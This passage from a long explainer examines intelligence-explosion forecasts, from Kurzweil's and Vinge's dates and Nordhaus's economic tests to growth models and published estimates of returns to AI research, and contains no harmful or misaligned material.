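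The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, interprets the old curve as a feedback loop in which more people produced more technology, which then supported more people. The loop broke when technology and wealth stopped leading to larger populations. He suggests that AI could restore it, because money could then buy more researchers directly. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* examines the same possibility. With enough automation, capital and technology could increase each other without population growth. It concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", partly because economic growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented.

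Population growth is therefore a real precedent for accelerating feedback, and it lasted for many centuries. It also shows that such feedback can fail well before it reaches a physical limit. One link in the loop stopped responding while there was still enough food and space, and no one could have predicted this from the 24 data points.

### Kurzweil's law and his dates

Kurzweil generalised from computing to technology as a whole. His law of accelerating returns holds that technology improves exponentially, because people use each generation of tools to make the next, and that the exponential rate also rises over time. In a passage quoted in *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he concluded that progress in the 21st century would equal about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the century's opening years.

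Ray Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity (2006) that information technology was doubling its power every year and would improve a billionfold in 25 years. Those two figures agree only if the doublings speed up. Doubling once a year for 25 years multiplies power by about 34 million. A billionfold gain in that time takes 30 doublings, or one every ten months on average.

Kurzweil used such trends to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. In *So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005), he expected machines to match human intelligence "within a quarter century" and then far exceed it. He chose 2045 because he calculated that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence when he wrote. He kept both dates in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

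Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, depends on where he puts the threshold, and a different threshold would give a different year. Unlike von Foerster's date, it is not a year in which anything becomes infinite. Kurzweil said so in his 2006 *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, where he compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that an outside observer can hardly see past.

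Vinge also based his date largely on the steady improvement of hardware. Markoff (2016) reported in the *New York Times* that Vinge's 1993 essay predicted superhuman machine intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. Neither the end of that range nor Kurzweil's date of 2029 has passed yet.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports that doubling times shrank in every series studied, which supports Kurzweil's claim that the exponential rate is itself rising. The difficulty is getting from hardware to intelligence. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) gives the figures for a typical calculation. He puts the human brain at up to 10¹⁸ computations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 managed 93 × 10¹⁵, and top speeds had been growing by 82% a year. At that rate, supercomputers would reach 10¹⁸ in about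 four years, in 2020 (Nordhaus wrote 2017, but his own numbers don't support it). The American supercomputer Frontier officially passed 10¹⁸ in 2022.

The forecast of computing speed was off by only two years. But reaching that speed did not give Frontier human intelligence, and Nordhaus had warned that speed would provide only the raw material for scientists to work with. Better estimates of the brain's computing capacity would not have helped much, because with speed growing 82% a year, a thousandfold error in the estimate moves the date by less than twelve years. The date depends far more on whether growth continues and on whether speed was what researchers lacked.

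Kurzweil's critics also doubted his choice of curves. Chollet complained in an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, that people support claims of exponential progress with bad measures, such as annual patent filings, which track how many people work in a field rather than how fast it advances. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Singularity Is Far*, raised the problem that what looks like exponential growth is the early part of an S-shaped curve.

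A made-up example shows how growth with a ceiling can look exponential at first. One quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year indefinitely. Another starts the same way but levels off towards a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and 31, too close for real data to distinguish. After ten years they stand at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. A forecaster with only five years of data can't infer the ceiling from the curve and needs some other knowledge of what limits the process.

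### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that gaps in the scientific understanding of human cognition could limit progress. They thought researchers could not write the software for a singularity without a deep understanding of cognition, so Kurzweil's timetable required neuroscience to accelerate massively. They saw no sign of that, because science advances irregularly, through slow laboratory work and occasional, unpredictable breakthroughs.

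Allen and Greaves also thought neuroscience would get harder as it advanced, because the further researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this the complexity brake. They said a singularity would be "a very long time coming", not that it was impossible.

Kurzweil replied within about a week. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, apparently without reading it, and had cited only a 2001 essay. He argued that software, like hardware, improves over time, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. He also argued that there is a limit to how complicated the brain's design can be, because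 the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes.

The first answer shows that software can improve quickly on a problem people already know how to state, but not that they will discover how to make a machine think. The second puts a limit on the length of the recipe, but a short recipe can still be very hard to understand.

The weakest part of Allen and Greaves's case was the assumption that AI had to wait for neuroscience. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out their reasoning, the software could come from understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating brains in some way, or building an equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake is mainly an argument about the first route. Developers have since built language models by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without a deep theory of human cognition. Kurzweil did not foresee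 this either. He expected reverse-engineering of the brain to provide much of what was needed, so even if his 2029 date turns out to be about right, he was partly wrong about how AI would get there.

The complexity brake rests on a more general claim, that discoveries get harder as a field matures, which is the same as Thorstad's objection about ideas. The claim may well apply to AI research, but predicting a date from it also requires an estimate of how fast research effort is growing.

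### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked what economic statistics should look like if an acceleration were on its way, and then checked them, rather than extending one curve to a distant threshold. The results below are from his 2017 draft, which used American data ending between 2012 and 2015. The journal version is Nordhaus (2021).

His starting point is that cheap computing does not by itself make an economy grow quickly, because people cannot eat electronic output and production also needs labour, energy and materials. Its effect on growth depends on how easily information technology can replace those other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses switch to information so heavily as its price falls that its share of total costs rises, and growth speeds up. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks, and growth comes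 to depend on whatever computers cannot replace.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1.25. Little seems to happen for decades, but after about 70 years growth becomes extremely fast. Wages also soar, because the economy grows faster than workers' share of income shrinks. Nordhaus counts growth of 20% a year as the Singularity.

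He ran six tests on the production side of the economy:

| Sign of an approaching Singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
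| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers themselves had recently fallen | Positive |
| Official figures hide fast productivity growth, which shows up outside the technology industries | No broad rise in those industries | Negative |

Only two of Nordhaus's six tests are positive, and neither suggests that a takeoff is near. In his simulation, growth visibly accelerates once capital receives about 80% of income. Extending the recent trend, he found that the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. The trend in information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. He was also unsure why capital's share was rising, since some analysts attribute much of the rise to housing or measurement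 error.

Another test was whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would speed up overall economic growth. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American consumption going back to 1929 and found that spending had shifted slightly away from those goods, enough to slow growth by about 0.1% a year. In the 2021 article, he tentatively concluded that the Singularity was not near and offered the tests as an early warning.

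By Nordhaus's figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, yet productivity growth slowed over the second half of that period. This is the most telling result against arguing directly from cheaper computing to faster progress in general, as Kurzweil does with his law. Anyone who argues this way has to explain why more than half a century of falling computing costs did so little to speed up progress.

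The tests provide less evidence about an intelligence explosion. As Hanson remarks in *Failed Singularity Model*, growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. It accelerates because businesses rely more and more on a kind of capital that improves at a fixed rate, and no machine in the model speeds up AI research. An intelligence explosion depends on AI systems reaching a level of research ability that no machine had reached in Nordhaus's data, so it could begin inside a few AI companies while national statistics still looked ordinary.

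Those data also end before the boom in AI investment. Spending on chips and data centres would tend to raise the share of information capital, one of the signs on Nordhaus's list, even if the investors were mistaken about what they were buying. A sustained rise in productivity growth would be much better evidence, although Nordhaus cautions that it could have other causes.

### What a missed date counts against

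When a date passes without the predicted event, the extrapolation was wrong. The missed date also refutes the mechanism only if the mechanism implied that date, as von Foerster's did. If population growth per person keeps rising in proportion to population, his formula gives a date in late 2026, so a world population of about eight billion refutes that rule as a lasting law.

Good's mechanism implies no date, so his missed forecast did not refute it. Likewise, if 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence, that will count only against Vinge's view of how soon better hardware would produce it. The same goes for Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045.

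A distant date is even weaker evidence. In *Are we approaching the singularity*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one contributor agreed that Nordhaus's six tests counted against an early singularity. Based only on economic arguments of this kind, they would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below half. They still saw a meaningful chance of one soon, and thought that even a singularity a hundred years away would be among the most important facts about the future.

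If defenders say that a missed date isn't evidence against the feedback loop, they can't use the smooth curve leading up to that date as evidence for it. Moore's law and the population record then show only that certain kinds of growth have happened before. The case for an explosion has to rest on the loop itself, particularly on how much each improvement in AI adds to the research that produces the next one.

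## Growth models: when does the feedback loop accelerate?

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort improves technology. When AI systems do the research, the equation gives an exact condition for the feedback loop to accelerate.

### The simplest model

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of compute. In an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the pace of progress depends on research effort, R, and on how far the technology has already come:

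growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 74%. The exponent β (beta) is above 0 and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate with the same researchers falls by 29% each time efficiency doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth must slow because A^(−β) keeps shrinking. In Jones's model, growth stays steady only if the number of researchers keeps rising.

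Now let AI systems take over all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. Doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R equals C × A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. If they are equal, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, it falls as A rises. The condition for acceleration is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

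The ratio is useful because researchers can estimate it from history. A technology improves at a steady rate only when rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, which happens when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort. So r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes AI systems four times as efficient, which is more than enough for them to supply the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.5, they become only 41% more efficient, which is too little to supply it.

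The number of chips affects how fast progress is, but not whether it accelerates, so a company with ten times as many chips will still see its loop slow down if r is below 1. This assumes that λ and β stay constant however far A rises, and that research needs only AI labour.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this is really a model of an explosion in the amount of AI labour. The AI systems become cheaper to run, not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because they could also use their research to increase their intelligence. (Ord writes r for 1 + λ − β instead, which exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases.)

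### A worked example

In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes a fixed multiple of the time the previous one took. The table shows the total number of months needed to complete a given number of doublings if the first takes six months. The last column assumes that no doubling can take less than a month. The values of r assume that no research work is duplicated (λ = 1).

| Doublings completed | Each takes 0.8 times as long as the last (r about 1.5) | All take equally long (r = 1) | Each takes 1.2 times as long (r about 0.8) | 0.8 times as long, but at least a month |
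|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 17.7 | 24 | 32.2 | 17.7 |
| 8 | 25.0 | 48 | 99.0 | 25.0 |
| 12 | 27.9 | 72 | 237.5 | 29.0 |
| 16 | 29.2 | 96 | 524.7 | 33.0 |
| 20 | 29.7 | 120 | 1,120.1 | 37.0 |

If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 30 months, because 6 + 4.8 + 3.84 + ... = 30. If every doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential. If each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, growth is slower than exponential.

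The one-month floor makes no difference for the first two years, or about eight doublings. After that, efficiency doubles once a month and never becomes infinite. Even with the floor, the AI systems are about 8,000 times as efficient after 30 months as they were at the start.

The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, the model reaches infinity after 29 months when λ is 1 and after 55 months when λ is 0.5.

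### Why the length of a cycle matters

Improvements in AI take time to feed back into research. Jones's equation leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain speeds up research immediately. Ord compares AI research to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart, where the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart because the sound takes that long to travel between them. In AI, the steps could be months or years apart, since a company has to train a new model before that model can help with the next one.

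Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time that one turn of the loop takes. Capability can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many turns fit in before that date, because a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total. The generation time therefore has to approach zero, and it has to fall fast enough. If the nth turn takes 1/n as long as the first, the total time still grows without limit. If it takes 1/n^1.01 as long, the total time is finite. Capability then becomes infinite as long as the gains add up without limit, which they do even if every turn adds the same small amount.

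Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, the nth turn takes 1/n as long as the first turn and multiplies A by 2^A, but A never reaches infinity in finite time. In the other, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first turn and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity by a finite date.

The mathematics is right, but these cases also show that whether A reaches infinity at a finite date can matter very little. Suppose A starts at 1 and the first turn takes six months. In the case without a finite date, A has more than 600 digits after four turns, which take just over a year. In the case with a finite date, A reaches infinity in about 50 years but has grown only about seventyfold after 25. Ord concedes that his classification depends on what happens at infinity and might not carry over to real processes that stop before then.

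Ord's more useful result is that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date. In Jones's equation with AI researchers, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but Ord shows that this is because the equation uses a power of A. If A instead rises at a rate proportional to A × log A, its growth rate keeps rising but A is finite at every date. That could happen if A counted AI researchers who learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil preferred this equation in 2003, partly because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

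With continuous feedback, only a narrow range of equations makes growth accelerate without capability becoming infinite at a finite date. But if feedback comes in turns of fixed length, this happens whenever the percentage gain per turn keeps rising. Suppose every turn takes six months, and successive turns multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three months to six weeks, but capability remains finite at every date. A shrinking doubling time is therefore evidence that capability growth is accelerating, but not that capability will ever become infinite. Ord suggests that governments or industry bodies ask AI companies to report their generation times (the length of each turn), which can't be inferred from doubling times.

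### Ceilings on level and on speed

Chips, algorithms or data could set the ceiling on capability. Limited resources could also set it, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, as could some weakness in the AI that started the process. Different explosions might therefore end at very different levels.

If every turn of the feedback loop improves capability by the same percentage, the growth rate rises as the turns get shorter. But if a turn can't take less than some minimum time, the rate stops rising once turns reach that minimum, and growth is exponential from then on.

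Ord thinks such a minimum is likely. An AI might redesign its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work, in seconds, but he expects those improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better methods for a model's main training run take months to develop, and a replacement for the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

He therefore finds it plausible that progress will be exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI systems take over the research, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. In this scenario, the acceleration ends when the cycles stop getting shorter, which may be long before capability reaches its ceiling.

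### Dividing the loop into links

In the simplest model, a 1% gain in software efficiency automatically gives 1% more research labour. Cunningham and colleagues divide this step into links they hope to measure separately. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and those systems then help find better algorithms.

Each link in a feedback loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. If 1% better algorithms raise capability by 1.5%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of discovery by 0.5%, the loop has a strength of 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Cunningham and colleagues add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. Progress accelerates if the total is above 1. With β at 0.6, the direct effect is 0.4 and the total is 1.15, so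 progress accelerates. In the simplest model, the loop has a strength of λ and the total is 1 − β + λ, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

Their definitions separate automation from acceleration. They call AI research automatable once AI systems can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people to do it because of regulation or slow adoption. Even full automation does not guarantee acceleration. In the simplest model, AI systems do all the research, but progress still slows if r is below 1.

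### When people, compute or data run short

Cunningham and colleagues then add scarce inputs: human researchers, data, and compute for training models, running experiments and running AI researchers. The condition keeps the same form, but the elasticities in it can fall. If people still have to choose which experiments to run, each further increase in how fast AI systems write code speeds up discovery by less.

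Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. The loop may accelerate at first and then stall, because the parts of model training that AI systems cannot improve eventually limit the whole, as in Thorstad's example of an algorithm that can only partly be sped up. The researchers expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

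A shortage of training compute could also stop the loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when training runs are large enough to use them. In that case, if training compute stays fixed, capability stalls however good the algorithms become. They cite Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that past algorithmic progress was strongly biased towards large training runs.

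Cunningham and colleagues give another explanation for that bias. Researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have ever more compute. AI systems working with a fixed amount might look for algorithms that suit small runs instead. We can't tell from past progress whether they would find any, because compute was growing throughout.

If suitable training data run out, better algorithms may stop improving AI systems' broad abilities, which could then lag behind the narrow ones used in AI research. Algorithmic progress could still accelerate, because it depends only on the narrow abilities. AI systems might relieve the data shortage by helping to create training material.

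### Revenue and investment

The growth models so far have held compute fixed, but better AI brings in more revenue, which companies can spend on more compute and data. Some of this spending pays for experiments and for running more AI systems as researchers. The rest makes the next AI systems more capable directly, through larger training runs, and this loop could cause acceleration even if AI systems did no AI research.

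The strengths of these loops add up. For example, if the research loop has a strength of 0.6, and spending adds 0.3 through training and data and 0.2 through research compute, the total is 1.1. Because this is above 1, progress accelerates, even though none of the loops is strong enough to cause this alone.

The result depends on investment rising in proportion to output or revenue. Outside investors now provide much of the money that AI companies spend, so that spending depends on investors' expectations as well as AI revenue. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, and leave them out when estimating its present strength.

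### How strong the loop is now

For that estimate, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition so that the product of three numbers must exceed 1: the response of research effort to AI capability, the response of capability to better algorithms, and r. Growth can therefore accelerate when r is below 1, or fail to accelerate when r is above 1, depending on the other two.

They set r at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the ECI, which rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The loop then sustains its own acceleration if each ECI point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

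The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the company's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

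Small changes to the inputs can reverse this conclusion. The 9% is an average, and if the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, it would be 19% a point. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that estimate would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% average. But if productivity had only doubled, the average gain would be 4% a point. And if companies are rapidly increasing the compute they use to run AI researchers, research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, and r is lower. The estimate makes it somewhat more likely that acceleration has not begun, but it is poor evidence of how far away acceleration is.

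### Two conditions instead of one

Jones's equation measures research effort with a single number, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and divides AI research into tasks instead.

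In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of compute. The numbers of people and chips stay fixed. Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and progress accelerates in the long run only if both r values are above 1.

If only efficiency improves quickly, AI systems finish their tasks almost at once, but the tasks that people still have to do soon hold up the research. If only capability improves quickly, AI systems can do a wider range of tasks, but the same number of systems, running on the same chips, has to cover them all, and ideas keep getting harder to find.

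In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do never reaches zero, but it has to shrink fast enough for the feedback loop to accelerate. Each time that share halves, people can concentrate on half as many tasks, which raises the limit that human labour sets on research. The limit rises about sixfold under Tadepalli's main assumption about how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. If extra work could not make up for it at all, the limit would only double.

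Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links in the research loop, so a strong link can compensate for a weak one. In Tadepalli's model, fast progress in efficiency cannot compensate for slow progress in capability, or the reverse, because research needs every task. Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates that returns are well above the threshold for capability but barely above it for efficiency. Both returns exceed the threshold in 49% of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

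The model leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so it may make acceleration look too easy. It also treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task, which makes acceleration look too hard if such judgement would transform research.

When both conditions hold, the model also reaches infinity by a definite date, but only because it assumes feedback without delay.

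### Delays, losses and links between companies

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds a delay to the equation and lets part of each improvement be lost. This yields a reproduction number, which works like Yudkowsky's k for a nuclear reactor. If the number is above 1, a small improvement in AI leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effect dies away.

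To calculate the reproduction number, Burtsev takes the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity and multiplies it by the share of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system. He then divides by the rate at which research gets harder. If all of the gain makes it into the next system and capability is the logarithm of A in Jones's equation, the reproduction number is r. It is lower for a company whose AI systems produce ideas faster than its staff can check them.

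As with r, more chips or staff speed up progress without moving the reproduction number across 1. A company can therefore progress rapidly without self-amplifying feedback, and its progress can look ordinary even when it has such feedback. The delay also limits how fast an improvement's effect can grow. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 per year, however much research the company does.

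Links between companies can sustain the feedback loop even when no company could sustain it alone. Suppose that an improvement at either of two companies leads to a further improvement 0.7 times as large at the same company and one 0.4 times as large at the other. Alone, each company's improvements would shrink with every cycle. But if both companies improve by one unit, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 units in the next cycle, which is above the threshold of 1.

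Self-amplification can also be temporary. Burtsev assumes that every research paradigm has a limit and that the difficulty of progress grows without bound as AI approaches it, so the reproduction number must eventually fall below 1. A breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of amplification. The table shows some of his scenarios, in which broad competence is halfway to the limit and superintelligence is four-fifths of the way there.

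| Feedback | Years to broad competence | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Always below the threshold | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Slightly above it for a time | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Far above it for a time | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Crossing the threshold is only partly a turning point here. Feedback that stays below it still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years, and crossing it briefly and slightly has a large and lasting effect.

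Burtsev offers these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. He chose the 24 years to match surveys of experts, but nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, the share of gains that survives or how fast research gets harder. The 72-year gap comes from his assumption that the pace of research falls with the square of the remaining distance to the limit. If the pace fell only in proportion to that distance, the gap would be about 32 years, and feedback could save much less time.

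## Estimates of diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In the growth models, the loop accelerates only if AI systems add to research effort faster than research gets harder. Economists have estimated how quickly research gets harder in several industries, and a few researchers have tried to do the same for AI. Some of their estimates imply that the loop would accelerate, and others imply that it would not.

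### Falling research productivity in the chip industry

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, a fixed number of researchers would keep the growth rate constant.

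The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law. According to the American think tank EIG, they found that keeping it going takes 18 times as much research as in 1971, the increase that Thorstad cited against Bostrom. Research productivity therefore fell by roughly 6.5% a year up to 2014. They found similar declines in other industries.

The value of r could still be above 1, because r compares the growth of the technology with the growth of the effort. Research effort on chips doubled about once every ten years, while transistor counts doubled every two. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistor counts, so r was about 5. If every doubling of transistor counts had doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated sharply. Progress did not accelerate in this way because people still did most of the research.

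The figure of 5 applies to transistor counts, though, and does not carry over to AI. A measure of how useful chips are might have grown much more slowly.

People also dispute why research productivity fell. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* accepts that research spending has grown much faster than its results, but argues that this is not because ideas have become harder to find. If so, estimates based on human research may be too pessimistic about AI researchers.

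### Estimates of r for AI software

To estimate r for AI software, researchers need to know how fast efficiency has improved and how fast research effort has grown. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software, using the number of researchers in each field as the measure of effort. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They compared this with the growth in researchers and put r at about 1.4.

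Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used these results in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Tadepalli lists these results alongside later estimates, including one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden and two by Ho and Parker Whitfill, all from 2025.

| Estimate | Software | Central r | Range |
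|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Epoch AI | Chess programs | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Epoch AI | Learning Atari-style tasks from less data | 1.6 | not given |
| Epoch AI | Linear programming | 1.1 | not given |
| Epoch AI | Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software, based on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
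| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Tadepalli | Running AI models | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one range is entirely above 1. Three estimates come from computer vision, so they are probably not independent. Among Epoch AI's results, Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition, because the other fields have less in common with the most advanced AI.

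The number of researchers is also a crude measure of effort. Their average ability may have changed as the field grew, and the count omits the compute they use for experiments. Most of the studies measure the compute needed to train a system, whereas the simplest growth model depends on the compute needed to run one. All the recorded research was done at human levels of ability, so the estimates cannot show what far more capable researchers would achieve.

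Forethought nevertheless thinks r is probably above 1. It argues that efficiency figures miss the new abilities that better software brings, and that these have recently made AI more useful than lower costs have. For example, ChatGPT was far more useful in conversation than the model it was based on, but nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency that improvement equals. Including such gains would raise r by an amount nobody has measured.

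The pace of software progress depends heavily on the exact value of r. Forethought supposes that software efficiency is doubling every month when AI systems take over all the research. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, and efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in the first year. At the recent pace, which Forethought estimates at one doubling every six months, that increase would take about two and a half years. If r is 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth less than 8. Efficiency in the model then becomes infinite in under three months, though physical limits would stop the growth before that point.

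An r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration but not a temporary burst. In their follow-up for Forethought, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. These probabilities are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, which cover the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and r. Their range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both a feedback loop that slows from the start and one that accelerates sharply.

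### How fast AI software becomes more efficient

Estimates of r are uncertain partly because it is unclear how fast efficiency improves. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and Tadepalli includes one below 1.5-fold.

The table shows the values of r implied by several of these estimates. The third column is the yearly growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, which is about 2.4-fold a year. The last column counts experimental compute as well as staff as research effort, following a calculation by Ho and Whitfill in which compute makes up two-thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year.

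| What the estimate covers | Yearly efficiency gain | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model training, only gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Language-model pretraining | 2.7-fold | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Running open models, inferred from prices | 3.2-fold | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| All stages of language-model development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.1 |
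| All stages of language-model development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so even this estimate does not settle whether r is above 1.

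The lowest figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold improvement in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed a factor of about 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 from changes that help equally at any size. If AI researchers had a fixed amount of training compute and could find only the second kind of improvement, the feedback loop would be very weak.

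That is an extreme case. A company with a fixed stock of chips would still have enough for large training runs, so it could keep using the innovations that work only at that scale, but it couldn't get further gains by making the runs ever larger. The right figure for such a company is probably between the extremes, but it is hard to say where.

Falling prices, by contrast, overstate progress, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper and when companies spend more compute on training a small model so that it costs less to run. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of better hardware and got the 3.2-fold figure in the table, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. Their estimate depends on a small set of open models (ones anyone can download and run)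 released over a short period.

Tadepalli gives this estimate half the weight and divides the other half equally among the figures for pretraining, image recognition and scale-independent gains. The weighted average is an r of 1.07 for efficiency. Leaving out the scale-independent figure would raise it to about 1.26, and counting compute as effort would lower it to 0.80. Another weakness is that the pretraining figures mostly cover the decade before 2023, while the staff figures cover the boom since late 2022. If companies hired unusually fast during the boom, dividing the pretraining figures by the staff figures understates r.

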